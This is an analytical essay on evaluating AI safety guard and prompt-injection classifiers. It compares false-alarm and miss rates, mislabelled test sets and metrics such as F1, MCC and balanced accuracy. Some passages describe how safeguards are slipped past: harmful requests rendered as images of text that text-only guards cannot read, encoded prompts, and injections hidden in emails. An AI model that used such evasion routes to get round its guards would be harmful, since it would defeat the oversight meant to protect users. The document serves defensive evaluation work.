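| Polyglot-DC2-Guard (the authors' own) | 9.8% | 7.2% |
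| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 17.8% | 90.5% |
| Polyglot-DC1-Guard (the authors' own) | 20.0% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B | 23.8% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B | 29.2% | 72.7% |

Both columns measure hard harmless inputs, but the guards rank differently in each. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is third best on PHTest and the worst on OR-Bench. The paper's own two guards are the only ones that do better on OR-Bench than on PHTest. Training data resembling OR-Bench would produce that pattern, so a buyer should ask about it before relying on the 7.2%. Llama Guard 4's low rates are at least partly explained by the fact that it also misses more harm. Its F1 on English prompts is more than ten points below that of every other guard in the comparison.

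The same kind of guard almost never raises a false alarm on ordinary requests. The *SingProbe Technical Report* gives rates on five collections: two of mathematics problems and one each of programming tasks, school science questions and general instructions. On average, Llama Guard 3 flagged 0.06% of the requests, while Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B flagged 0.03%, or 0.18% when "controversial" counted as a flag, compared with 23.8% on PHTest.

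Both false-alarm rates are correct. Most users of a homework helper would experience something closer to the low rate, and a toxicologist something closer to the high one. A vendor can truthfully advertise either, so a false-alarm rate is close to meaningless unless the vendor names the harmless set.

The ordinary average also hides differences. Three of the five collections contain only mathematics or code, and hardly any guard flagged anything in them. Granite Guardian 4.1 flagged an average of 0.65% across the five collections, but 2.86% of the science questions. A school that looked only at the average would underestimate its false alarms on science questions by a factor of about four.

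### The ShieldGemma puzzle

Published results for ShieldGemma, Google's guard model, differ on which kind of error it mostly makes. *TRACE* reports that it flags safe content at a far higher rate than it misses harmful content, but in other tests it mostly misses harm.

ShieldGemma detects four kinds of harm: sexually explicit content, dangerous content, hate and harassment. The tester includes a policy in the prompt, and the model outputs "yes" or "no" for whether the text violates that policy. Results from two tests could differ because of the model size, the policy wording or the threshold.

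| Test | Sizes tested | How the tester got a flag | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TRACE* | 2B and 9B | The model's most likely answer | F1 on prompts of 49 (2B) and 60 (9B), with false alarms far more common than misses |
| Kang and colleagues | 2B and 9B | The model's own verdict, without a tuned score | 2B caught 0% to 5% of harm in ten of twelve subject areas; 9B caught 1% to 35% in eleven |
| *SingProbe Technical Report* | 9B | Not tuned by the tester as far as the results show | Flagged 0.23% of ordinary requests; F1 between 53 and 81 on five of six prompt sets |

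Size can't be the explanation, because *TRACE* and Kang and colleagues tested the same two sizes. The threshold is an unlikely explanation, because both teams used the model's verdict, and choosing the more likely of "yes" and "no" is the same as using a threshold of 0.5.

ShieldGemma's narrow policy explains many of the misses. Kang and colleagues' prompts cover fields such as finance and law, where the 2B model caught nothing, and most financial misconduct falls outside ShieldGemma's four categories. In the SingProbe results, the 9B model has the highest F1 of any system on OpenAI's moderation set, which covers similar kinds of harm to its own policy, and the lowest on ExpGuardTest, which covers specialist fields. But the policy can't explain all the misses, because the 2B model still caught only about 3% of the harm on social media content, where hate and harassment are common.

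A narrow policy should produce few false alarms, which makes the *TRACE* result stranger and suggests that something went wrong in that test. With 57% of prompts labelled unsafe, a guard that flagged everything would score an F1 of about 73, and one that guessed at random would score about 53. The 2B model scored 49. For its false-alarm rate to exceed its miss rate at that score, it must have flagged more than half of the harmless prompts and a smaller share of the harmful ones, which oversensitivity alone wouldn't explain. For example, it would get that score by flagging 80% of the harmless prompts and 52.5% of the harmful ones.

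The results on prompts that attackers had encoded to hide their meaning offer another clue. On these, the 2B and 9B models have identical F1 scores, to two decimal places, for prompts, reasoning and final answers in both English and Chinese. Two different models would be unlikely to match so exactly unless both gave every item the same label. That label must have been "unsafe", because a guard that flags nothing has an F1 of zero.

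The testers may have swapped "yes" and "no" when they converted answers into labels, which would fit all of these results. With the swap undone, the guard in the example above would flag 20% of harmless prompts and 47.5% of harmful ones. It would flag no encoded text, as expected of a guard that can't decode it. This is a guess, and an unsuitable policy text could also have distorted the answers. Either way, *TRACE* is weak evidence that ShieldGemma flags too much. There is better evidence that it misses a lot of harmful input, especially outside its four categories.

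A tester can catch this kind of fault in minutes by running twenty obviously harmful and twenty obviously harmless prompts before the full test and reading the raw answers. After the full test, the tester can compare the final score with the score from flagging every input.

### Wrong labels in the harmless set

Some prompts in a supposedly harmless set are harmful. Every time a classifier correctly flags one, the test counts a false alarm. Write *e* for the share of the set that is really harmful, *f* for the true false-alarm rate and *d* for the share of those mislabelled prompts that the classifier flags. Then:

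measured false-alarm rate = (1 − *e*) × *f* + *e* × *d*

When ordinary traffic serves as the harmless test set, even a few harmful prompts mislabeled as harmless can distort the measured false-positive rate. Suppose one prompt in a thousand is harmful, and a classifier flags 90% of those and 0.05% of the rest. The measured rate is then 0.14%, but nearly two thirds of the flagged prompts are harmful ones with the wrong label. The *SingProbe Technical Report* warns of this problem in its five everyday collections. Nobody has checked them thoroughly for unsafe material, so the true false-positive rates may be slightly lower than the published ones.

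On hard test sets, wrong labels can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. Suppose 5% of the prompts labelled harmless are actually harmful. Guard A flags 10% of the truly harmless prompts and 50% of the mislabelled ones, so its measured false-positive rate is about 12%. Guard B flags 9% of the truly harmless prompts and 90% of the mislabelled ones, so its measured rate is about 13%, which is worse than A's even though B is more accurate on both kinds of prompt.

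A harmless test set is more likely to contain harmful prompts if its prompts were chosen because other models refused them. If 1% of OR-Bench's 80,000 prompts were harmful (an invented rate), strong chat models would refuse those 800 more often than the rest, so they would be heavily overrepresented in the hard subset of about 1,000. Part of gpt-oss-safeguard's 90.5% could come from such prompts, and the only way to find out is to read the prompts it flagged.

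Many of *TRACE*'s encoded prompts are probably mislabeled. If ShieldGemma flagged all of them, its F1 of 47.3 implies that only about 31% are labeled unsafe. Yet they come from a collection of unsafe prompts to which its makers had applied attacks. Three language models assigned *TRACE*'s labels by majority vote, and they may have labeled many prompts safe because they couldn't decode them. If so, when a guard decodes these prompts and correctly flags them, its flags are counted as false alarms.

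To correct labeling errors, people can relabel the prompts without knowing what the classifier decided. Checking only the flagged prompts that were labeled harmless takes less work because there are so few, but it can only lower the measured false-alarm rate, which biases the result in the classifier's favor. A fair audit also relabels the prompts labeled harmful that the classifier let through, along with a random sample of the rest.

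### How many prompts are enough

A rate from a few hundred prompts is an estimate. Ten flags among XSTest's 250 harmless prompts is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.2% to 7.2%. The interval comes from Wilson's formula, which works better than the usual textbook one when flags are rare:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of prompts and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval narrows slowly as *n* grows.

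| Flags | Harmless prompts | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 250 | 4% | 2.2% to 7.2% |
| 40 | 1,000 | 4% | 3.0% to 5.4% |
| 160 | 4,000 | 4% | 3.4% to 4.7% |

Halving the width takes about four times as many prompts.

A classifier that flags none of 300 ordinary prompts could still have a false-flag rate near 1%. At a true rate of 1%, the chance of seeing no flags in 300 prompts is 0.99^300, or about 5%. As a rule of thumb, when a test produces no flags, the 95% upper limit on the rate is 3 divided by the number of prompts. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 ordinary prompts with no flags.

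The same rule applies to harmful inputs. If BELLS divides its 330 direct harmful prompts evenly among 11 categories, each has 30. A product that caught none of the 30 could still have a true detection rate of up to about 10%, which would still be terrible for a safety product.

Small sets also make close comparisons unreliable. The LR-GUARD paper presents a false-alarm rate of 4.0% on XSTest as an improvement over the 4.8% of its teacher, a much slower system that writes out its reasoning. The difference is 10 false alarms against 12. Both systems answered the same prompts, so only the prompts on which they disagreed help show which is more accurate. At best for LR-GUARD, they disagreed on two prompts and it was right on both, which would happen by chance a quarter of the time if the systems were equally accurate. CeSIA similarly reports that a vote among three language models raised the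 best detection rate from 90% to 94%, on a set of 100 harmful and harmless prompts. If half were harmful, the vote caught two more of them.

The formulas assume that prompts are independent, but variants of one prompt aren't, because a classifier that recognises the original will tend to recognise its variants too. BELLS's 5,000 disguised variants come from at most 990 originals, and Kang and colleagues' model wrote violating examples ten at a time from a single rule. For such sets, the tester should repeatedly draw whole families of related prompts at random, with replacement, recompute the rate each time, and take the range that covers the middle 95% of the results.

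## What each combined score hides, worked out with numbers

A test with harmful and harmless inputs gives at least two figures, and most published results combine them into one score. Many different pairs of accuracies give the same combined score, and the formulas below show which ones. In these formulas, *H* is harmful-input accuracy, *S* is harmless-input accuracy and *p* is the prevalence of harmful inputs in the test set, all as fractions. The false-alarm rate is 1 − *S*.

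### Accuracy and balanced accuracy

Plain accuracy is the share of all inputs that the classifier labels correctly:

accuracy = *p* × *H* + (1 − *p*) × *S*

Plain accuracy is a weighted mean of harmful-input and harmless-input accuracy, and whoever assembled the test set chose the weights. On a set that is 7% harmful, an accuracy of 0.93 could come from a classifier that catches every harmful input and passes 92.5% of the harmless ones, or from one that never flags anything. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, give a case where the useless classifier has the higher accuracy. Of 10,000 inputs, 1% belong to the class to be detected. A rule that never flags scores 0.990, while a model that catches 80 of the 100 positives and passes 95% of the rest scores 0.949.

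Balanced accuracy gives the two sides equal weight whatever the prevalence:

balanced accuracy = (*H* + *S*) ÷ 2

Balanced accuracy is the average of a classifier's accuracy on harmful inputs and its accuracy on harmless ones, so two classifiers get the same score whenever their two accuracies have the same sum. A classifier that is right on 99% of harmful inputs and 61% of harmless ones scores 0.80, and it wrongly stops 39 of every 100 harmless requests. A classifier with those accuracies swapped also scores 0.80, but it lets 39 of every 100 harmful requests through.

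Balanced accuracy does limit how low either accuracy can be. Neither can exceed 1, so if the balanced accuracy is *b*, the lower of the two is at least 2*b* − 1. At a balanced accuracy of 0.95, both accuracies are at least 90%. At 0.80 the minimum is only 60%, and at 0.75 it is 50%.

### The mean over several test columns

Many results tables have a column for each test set and an average at the end. If *k* columns contain only harmful inputs and *m* columns contain only harmless ones, then:

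column mean = (*k* × *H* + *m* × *S*) ÷ (*k* + *m*)

*H* and *S* are the average accuracies over the harmful and harmless columns. The formula is plain accuracy with an artificial prevalence of *k* ÷ (*k* + *m*), which depends on the number of columns, not the number of inputs in them. With one harmful column and two harmless ones, a point of harmless-input accuracy raises the mean as much as two points of harmful-input accuracy. A mean of 0.80 could then come from a classifier that catches every harmful input and passes 70% of harmless ones, or from one that passes every harmless input and catches only 40% of harmful ones.

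### F1 and macro-F1

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and harmful-input accuracy. In terms of counts, it is twice the number of harmful inputs caught, divided by that same number plus the misses and the false alarms:

F1 = 2 × caught ÷ (2 × caught + missed + false alarms)

F1 does not include the number of harmless inputs correctly passed. Baygin and colleagues fix the counts at 90 caught, 10 missed and 10 false alarms, which gives an F1 of 0.90. The score is the same whether the classifier correctly passed 10,000 other harmless inputs, a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, or passed none, a false-alarm rate of 100%.

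Dividing by the number of harmful inputs puts the formula in terms of the two accuracies:

F1 = 2*H* ÷ [1 + *H* + (1 − *S*) × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*]

To find the pairs that share a score *F*, solve for *H*:

*H* = [*F* ÷ (2 − *F*)] × [1 + (1 − *S*) × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*]

On a test set where half the inputs are harmful, a classifier that flags no harmless inputs but misses a third of the harmful ones has an F1 of 0.80. A classifier that catches every harmful input but also flags half of the harmless ones gets the same score.

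F1 also depends on which class the tester calls positive. In another of Baygin and colleagues' examples, the same confusion matrix gives 0.727 with the rare class as positive and 0.984 with the common one. Macro-F1 removes that choice by computing F1 once for each class and taking the plain mean. If half the inputs are harmful, the result simplifies to:

macro-F1 = (4*b* − *d*²) ÷ (4 − *d*²)

where *b* is balanced accuracy and *d* is the difference between *H* and *S*. Because *d* is squared, its sign disappears, so on such a set macro-F1 can't tell a classifier that flags too much from one that flags too little. The penalty for being lopsided is also tiny. Accuracies of 80% and 80% give 0.80, and accuracies of 99% and 61% give 0.79.

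This table shows scores for three invented classifiers, each with a balanced accuracy of 0.80. It includes the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the ordinary correlation between true labels and flags when both are written as 0 or 1.

| Score | Strict (*H* 99%, *S* 61%) | Even (*H* 80%, *S* 80%) | Lenient (*H* 61%, *S* 99%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
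| Mean of one harmful and two harmless columns | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Accuracy, 50% harmful | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy, 7% harmful | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| F1, 50% harmful | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| F1, 7% harmful | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| Macro-F1, 50% harmful | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Macro-F1, 7% harmful | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| MCC, 50% harmful | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| MCC, 7% harmful | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.69 |

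The strict classifier has the highest F1 on the half-harmful set and the lowest on the other, although the classifier behaves the same way on both. Vendors of strict and lenient classifiers could therefore each find a test set on which their own product scores highest.

### The same guard, two F1 scores

Suppose a guard catches 90% of harmful inputs and flags 5% of harmless ones, wherever anyone tests it.

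| Prevalence in the test set | Precision | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.925 |
| 44% | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.925 |
| 7% | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.925 |
| 1% | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.925 |

The 44% and 7% rows match the shares of harmful prompts in WildGuardTest and ToxicChat. A guard whose F1 falls from 92 on the first to 70 on the second may have the same harmful-input accuracy and the same harmless-input accuracy on both. Harmless prompts outnumber harmful ones by 13 to 1 in ToxicChat, so the same 5% false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms for each harmful prompt caught than it does in WildGuardTest.

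*Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) shows mathematically that F1 falls as prevalence falls if the two accuracies stay fixed. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) compares seven summary scores across 9,261 combinations of prevalence and the two accuracies. F1 had the weakest correlations with the other scores, between 0.64 and 0.69, which the paper attributes to F1 ignoring true negatives. The paper also shows that plain accuracy rises with prevalence when a classifier is more accurate on harmful inputs than on harmless ones, and falls when the reverse is true.

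Comparing or averaging F1 scores from test sets with different prevalence can mislead unless the reader first works out how much prevalence alone changes the scores. Even on a single test set, F1 is a poor guide to precision in use, because real traffic usually contains a far smaller share of harmful inputs than the test set.

### What accuracy hid in Safety-Flag

About half the items in Hu's Safety-Flag benchmark are harmful, so plain accuracy and balanced accuracy are nearly the same there. But neither score shows whether a model is missing harmful inputs or flagging harmless ones.

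| Model | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.864 | 0.863 | 18.6% | 8.7% |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 0.856 | 0.853 | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.847 | 0.843 | 5.7% | 24.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.827 | 0.824 | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.678 | 0.639 | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.536 | 0.443 | 84.8% | 7.7% |

Two points of accuracy separate Gemma-2-9B from gpt-4.1-mini. On 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful items, those rates would give Gemma 272 false alarms and 75 misses, and gpt-4.1-mini 57 false alarms and 249 misses. The total number of errors is similar (347 against 306), but an operator who swapped one for the other would see false alarms fall by four fifths and misses more than triple. The top two rows come even closer to being mirror images, with less than a point of accuracy between them. (Hu ran Qwen2.5-32B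 at mixed numerical precision and leaves it out of the formal ranking, so its exact figures are provisional.)

Accuracy does show that Llama-3.1-8B performs poorly, because its score of 0.536 on a balanced set is close to the 0.5 a model would get by ignoring the input. OLMo-2-7B's score of 0.678 is harder to interpret. A model that flagged 54% of harmless items and missed 10% of harmful ones would get about the same score, but OLMo makes the reverse errors.

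The two error rates in the table are averages over seven test sets, and Hu's results for individual sets can differ greatly from them. Mistral-7B flags too much on average, with 40% false alarms and 10% misses, but on BeaverTails, a set of prompts paired with replies, it flagged 22% of the harmless items and missed 38% of the harmful ones. OLMo missed 94% of the harmful items on BeaverTails, but on Aegis its false alarm rate (41%) was higher than its miss rate (21%).

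#### Dedicated guards

Hu also ran four guards built for moderation on six of the sets, leaving out one about everyday ethics because it falls outside their purpose. The last column below is the mean of the two accuracies.

| System | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 13.1% | 10.9% | 0.88 |
| Aegis 7B | 18.7% | 16.7% | 0.82 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 0.80 |
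| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 0.73 |
| Mean of six general-purpose models | 32.9% | 18.2% | 0.74 |

ShieldGemma has about the same balanced accuracy as the average general-purpose model. But it raises about a ninth as many false alarms and misses nearly three times as many harmful inputs, which fits the earlier evidence that most of its errors are misses.

Hu concludes that dedicated guards raise fewer false alarms than general-purpose models, but that several miss more harm outside the categories they were built for. Llama-3.1-8B exaggerates the difference in false alarms because it raises the general-purpose mean considerably. Without it, the mean false-alarm rate would be about 23%. All four guards still have lower rates than that, although Aegis has a higher rate than OLMo or Qwen2.5-7B. WildGuard and Aegis were also trained on data that overlaps the test sets of the same names, which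 may make their results look better than they are.

#### Swapping two letters

Each general-purpose model had to answer (A) to flag an item or (B) to let it through. As a check, Hu swapped the two letters for four of the models on three test sets.

| Model and test set | Original letters: false alarms / misses | Letters swapped: false alarms / misses | Balanced accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
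| Gemma-2-9B, WildGuard | 25% / 12% | 6% / 30% | 0.815, 0.82 |
| OLMo-2-7B, WildGuard | 5% / 33% | 31% / 9% | 0.81, 0.80 |
| Gemma-2-9B, Ethics | 26% / 6% | 4% / 46% | 0.84, 0.75 |
| OLMo-2-7B, Ethics | 3% / 80% | 73% / 2% | 0.585, 0.625 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, XSTest | 97% / 0% | 33% / 3% | 0.515, 0.82 |

On the WildGuard items, both Gemma and OLMo went from mostly making one type of error to mostly making the other, but balanced accuracy moved by a point or less. A tester tracking only the average would have concluded that the swap had no effect.

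Hu describes a position bias only in Gemma and OLMo, because they were the only models whose main error switched from one type to the other. Changing the lettering also had a large effect on Llama-3.1-8B, whose false-alarm rate fell by 32 to 64 points on the three sets but remained the larger of its two errors. The 85% in the main results therefore describes Llama-3.1-8B with one particular prompt, and a different lettering would have made the model look much less extreme. Rewording the instructions mattered less and left the main error unchanged in 11 of 12 cases. Hu compares the models using the same prompt and lettering, which can't show how each model would do with the prompt that suits it best.

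### Two harmless columns and one attack column

Li and Liu's main table for InjecGuard, their prompt-injection detector, has separate accuracy columns for two sets of harmless inputs (NotInject and ordinary inputs) and for attacks. The headline score is the mean of the three columns, which gives harmless inputs two thirds of the weight. The last column below merges the two harmless columns before averaging them with the attack column, so harmless inputs and attacks each count for half.

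| System | NotInject passed | Ordinary harmless passed | Attacks caught | Published mean | Mean with harmless columns merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.73% | 90.78% | 79.10% | 85.53% | 83.9% |
| InjecGuard | 87.32% | 85.74% | 77.39% | 83.48% | 82.0% |
| LakeraGuard | 87.61% | 90.89% | 53.19% | 77.23% | 71.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.71% | 95.18% | 28.28% | 74.39% | 62.9% |
| *Never flags* | *100%* | *100%* | *0%* | *66.7%* | *50%* |
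| ProtectAIv2 | 56.64% | 86.20% | 48.60% | 63.81% | 60.0% |
| Llama-2-chat | 76.40% | 61.03% | 31.09% | 56.17% | 49.9% |
| Fmops | 5.60% | 34.63% | 93.50% | 44.58% | 56.8% |
| Deepset | 5.31% | 34.06% | 91.50% | 43.62% | 55.6% |
| PromptGuard | 0.88% | 26.82% | 97.10% | 41.60% | 55.5% |
| *Flags everything* | *0%* | *0%* | *100%* | *33.3%* | *50%* |

Llama Guard 3 comes fourth in the published ranking, with a combined score of 74.39%, even though it misses almost three quarters of the attacks. Meta built it for general content moderation, so I don't count its failure to recognise injections against the model. The combined score is flawed because missing so many attacks lowers it so little. A detector that caught every attack and rejected 38% of harmless inputs would also score 74.39%.

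A program that never flags anything would score 66.7% on the published measure, higher than ProtectAIv2, Fmops, Deepset and the first version of Meta's PromptGuard, the four open-source detectors that Li and Liu compare with their own. Three of the four reject most harmless inputs and should score poorly. But each of them separates attacks from harmless text at least slightly, so a metric that ranks them below a program with no ability to do so is measuring the wrong thing.

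Merging the harmless columns puts all four above the two constant programs. Llama Guard 3 loses 11.5 points, and its lead over ProtectAIv2 shrinks from 10.6 points to under 3. Llama-2-chat drops from sixth place to last, almost exactly at coin-toss level. InjecGuard keeps its position. Li and Liu report a 30.8% improvement over ProtectAIv2, which is the relative difference between two means about 20 points apart. The merged score would raise that figure to nearly 37%, so their choice of average did not create the improvement.

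The weighting does change the verdict on one step in the method. Adding 435 generated attacks to the training data lowered the published mean from 74.64% to 73.87%, but with the harmless columns merged, the mean rises from 73.5% to 74.4%. Whether those examples helped or hurt depends on how many columns of harmless inputs the table has. The weighting matters less for the number of generated harmless examples, since 1,000 beats 2,000 by 0.2 points on the published mean and by 1.7 points on the merged one.

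The attack column is also an average, combining injections from a benchmark called PINT with injections from BIPIA, where the attack sits inside other material such as an email. ProtectAIv2 caught 89% of the first group and 9% of the second, so its average of 49% is far from its rate on either. LakeraGuard caught 96% and 12%. InjecGuard caught 86% and 68%, with help from 558 attacks in its training data that came from BIPIA's training split.

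Merging the columns still doesn't produce a neutral score, because it gives NotInject's 339 deliberately difficult prompts as much weight as all the ordinary harmless inputs together, and few operators have traffic with that mix. A tester should therefore keep the columns separate, as Li and Liu do in their table before giving the average.

### The constant-classifier check

Readers can check a combined score before trusting it by calculating it for a classifier that flags everything and for one that flags nothing. Neither can distinguish harmful inputs from harmless ones, so if either scores highly, the pass mark needs to be much higher than it might seem.

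| Score | Flags everything | Flags nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | *p* | 1 − *p* |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean of *k* harmful and *m* harmless columns | *k* ÷ (*k* + *m*) | *m* ÷ (*k* + *m*) |
| F1 | 2*p* ÷ (1 + *p*) | 0 |
| Macro-F1 | *p* ÷ (1 + *p*) | (1 − *p*) ÷ (2 − *p*) |
| MCC | undefined (0 ÷ 0) | undefined (0 ÷ 0) |

Flagging everything earns an F1 of 2*p* ÷ (1 + *p*), where *p* is the share of inputs that are harmful. A tester can calculate this from the number of harmful and harmless inputs in the test, or in each column. On a half-harmful set it is 0.67, which many readers would take for the score of a mediocre but working guard. On a set that is 80% harmful it is 0.89. Flagging inputs at random, at any rate below 100%, scores lower, so this is the highest F1 a tester should expect from a classifier with no skill.

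Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* shows why a score should be reported with the prevalence, the share of inputs that are attacks. On a test that mixed emails containing injected instructions with harmless prompts from WildGuardMix, the Deepset detector had a recall of 1.0, a precision of 0.64 and an F1 of 0.78. A detector that flagged every input would get the same figures if 64% of the inputs were attacks. If the true share was lower, Deepset must have let some of the harmless prompts through, but we can't tell from these three scores alone whether it was.

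A change in input format alone can make a real guard act as a constant classifier. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) sent 100 plainly written harmful requests to two text-only guards. WildGuard blocked all 100 and Llama Guard 3 blocked 81. They then turned the same requests into pictures of text, with a fixed sentence asking the model to answer the question in the image. Neither guard blocked any of them. The guards also blocked none of the 100 hard and 100 ordinary harmless requests presented the same way.

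Neither guard can read images, so each processed only the fixed sentence and gave the same answer for all 300 inputs. Testing only harmful images would give a miss rate of 100% and make the guards look like very inaccurate detectors, while testing only harmless images would make them look perfect. Averaging the three groups, as in Li and Liu's table, gives 66.7%.

Measuring the whole system instead of the guard would also have hidden the failure, because one of the chat models behind these guards refused many of the requests itself. With a text-only guard, the system refused 91 of 100 harmful image requests, but none of those refusals came from the guard. With a guard that can read images, the system refused all 100, and 99 of those refusals came from the guard.

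For the text results in the same study, Zhang and colleagues subtract the share of harmless requests blocked from the share of harmful requests blocked. WildGuard blocked 100% of the harmful requests and Llama Guard 3 blocked 81%. On hard harmless requests, the difference was 22 points for WildGuard and 71 for Llama Guard 3, so WildGuard must have blocked 78 of the 100 hard harmless requests and Llama Guard 3 only 10. WildGuard is therefore better on harmful requests alone but far worse when the harmless ones are included, with a balanced accuracy of 0.61 against 0.855 for Llama Guard 3.

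A classifier can pass the check and still miss most attacks. Llama Guard 3 scores higher than both constant classifiers on Li and Liu's published mean, but it misses 72% of the attacks.

### Youden's J and the Matthews coefficient

The difference that Zhang and colleagues compute has a name, Youden's J. It is harmful-input accuracy minus the false-alarm rate:

*J* = *H* + *S* − 1 = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1

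J ranks classifiers exactly as balanced accuracy does, but it puts both constant classifiers at 0 instead of 0.5. This makes weak results easier to recognise. For example, a J of 0.22 shows how little a classifier distinguishes the two kinds of input, while the equivalent balanced accuracy of 0.61 may look passable.

The Matthews coefficient starts from the same quantity and adjusts it for prevalence. If *q* is the share of all inputs that the classifier flags, then:

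MCC = *J* × √[*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *q*(1 − *q*)]

MCC equals J when the share of inputs a classifier flags equals the share that are harmful. When harm is rare and the classifier flags far more inputs than are harmful, MCC drops well below J. The strict classifier in the earlier table flags 43% of the inputs on a set that is 7% harmful, so its MCC is only 0.31, while its J is 0.60.

Supporters of MCC regard this as its main advantage. *The MCC-F1 curve* (2020) correctly objects that balanced accuracy can stay high when precision is low. Baygin and colleagues take a classifier with accuracies of 80% and 90% and lower the prevalence from 50% to 0.1%. Precision falls from 0.889 to 0.008, so more than 99% of flags are false alarms. MCC falls from 0.704 to 0.074, while balanced accuracy stays at 0.850.

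MCC gives that warning only if the test set has the same prevalence as real traffic, which is rare in guard benchmarks. On a half-harmful set, MCC is even slightly higher for the lopsided classifiers, at 0.65 for both the strict and lenient ones and 0.60 for the even one. An operator who knows the two accuracies can calculate precision for any prevalence, which is more direct than inferring a problem from MCC.

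### The case for balanced accuracy

If a table has room for only one number at a single threshold, balanced accuracy is the best of these scores. It doesn't change when the tester adds more harmless inputs of the same kind or swaps which class counts as positive, and it gives every constant classifier exactly 0.5. AUROC measures something different because it summarises all thresholds at once.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, make a more specific argument for it. They work at Meta and study judges, classifiers that label the outputs of AI models so that researchers can compare how often each model misbehaves. If a model truly misbehaves at a rate *x*, the judge will report:

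measured rate = *H* × *x* + (1 − *S*) × (1 − *x*)

The difference between two models' measured rates of misbehavior is the true difference multiplied by *J*. Suppose one model misbehaves 10% of the time and another 20%, and the judge is 90% accurate on harmful outputs and 80% accurate on harmless ones. The measured rates are then 27% and 34%. Both are too high, and the gap between them is 7 points instead of 10, because *J* is 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. A judge with a higher *J* preserves more of the gap, so it makes sense to choose judges by *J* or, equivalently, by balanced accuracy.

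Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Choosing by balanced accuracy selected the judge that ranked models best 75.2% of the time, compared with 70.7% for macro-F1, 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. The simulation drew each judge's detection rate and false-alarm rate independently from the full range between 0 and 1, so about half of the judges were worse than a coin toss. The algebra makes the ordering of the metrics believable, but the margins could be quite different among judges that anyone would consider using.

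Their argument doesn't fully apply to a moderation filter, whose operator wants to stop harmful inputs rather than compare rates. In one of their examples, which shows where the argument fails, two judges labelled 1,000 responses, 83 of which were violations.

| | Violations missed | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 20 of 83 | 133 of 917 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
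| Judge B | 36 of 83 | 69 of 917 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.75 |

Collot and colleagues say that balanced accuracy correctly picks judge A and that the other scores pick the wrong one. That follows from their derivation when the judge is used to compare models. Used as a filter, judge A would catch 16 more violations than B but raise 64 more false alarms, or four for each extra violation caught. Some operators would readily accept that tradeoff and others would not.

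Balanced accuracy gives more weight to errors on the smaller class. Here one violation is 1/83 of its class and one harmless response is 1/917 of its class, so a miss lowers the score about 11 times as much as a false alarm. On a set that is 7% harmful the ratio is about 13, and on a half-harmful set it is 1. Prevalence therefore changes the weight of each error, even though it doesn't change the score when accuracy on each class stays the same. Collot and colleagues accept that safety teams may need very high detection even at the expense of balanced accuracy, and they advise checking the confusion matrix and the error rates for each class alongside it.

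## Why results are published as one number, and how to recover the two accuracies

Anyone who can calculate F1 already has the counts for both accuracies, and publishing them would take only another column or two, but many papers leave them out. *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2026) compares 17 systems on eight test sets, and its main table gives one F1 score per set and the average of the eight. If a paper also gives a second measure, such as recall or precision, a reader can usually calculate the missing accuracy in one line of arithmetic.

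### Stated reasons and likely ones

Researchers often explain why they chose a particular score, but rarely why they stopped at one.

One stated reason for publishing only F1 is that it reflects both kinds of error, though many different pairs of accuracies give the same F1. Artificial Analysis introduces F1 as covering both in its comparison of guards, since it combines precision and recall and so requires a guard to catch unsafe content without raising too many false alarms.

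Another stated reason is convenience. Bassani and Sanchez (2024) chose F1 and recall for *GuardBench*, a benchmark of 40 datasets, partly because neither metric requires a guard model's output probabilities, which vendors of closed models may not reveal. They rejected a common alternative, the area under the precision-recall curve, because they found it overemphasised precision at the expense of recall.

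The remaining reasons are inferences from how people use scores. To rank classifiers, a leaderboard has to sort them by a single column. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) reports six measures for each of 14 guards but ranks them by recall throughout.

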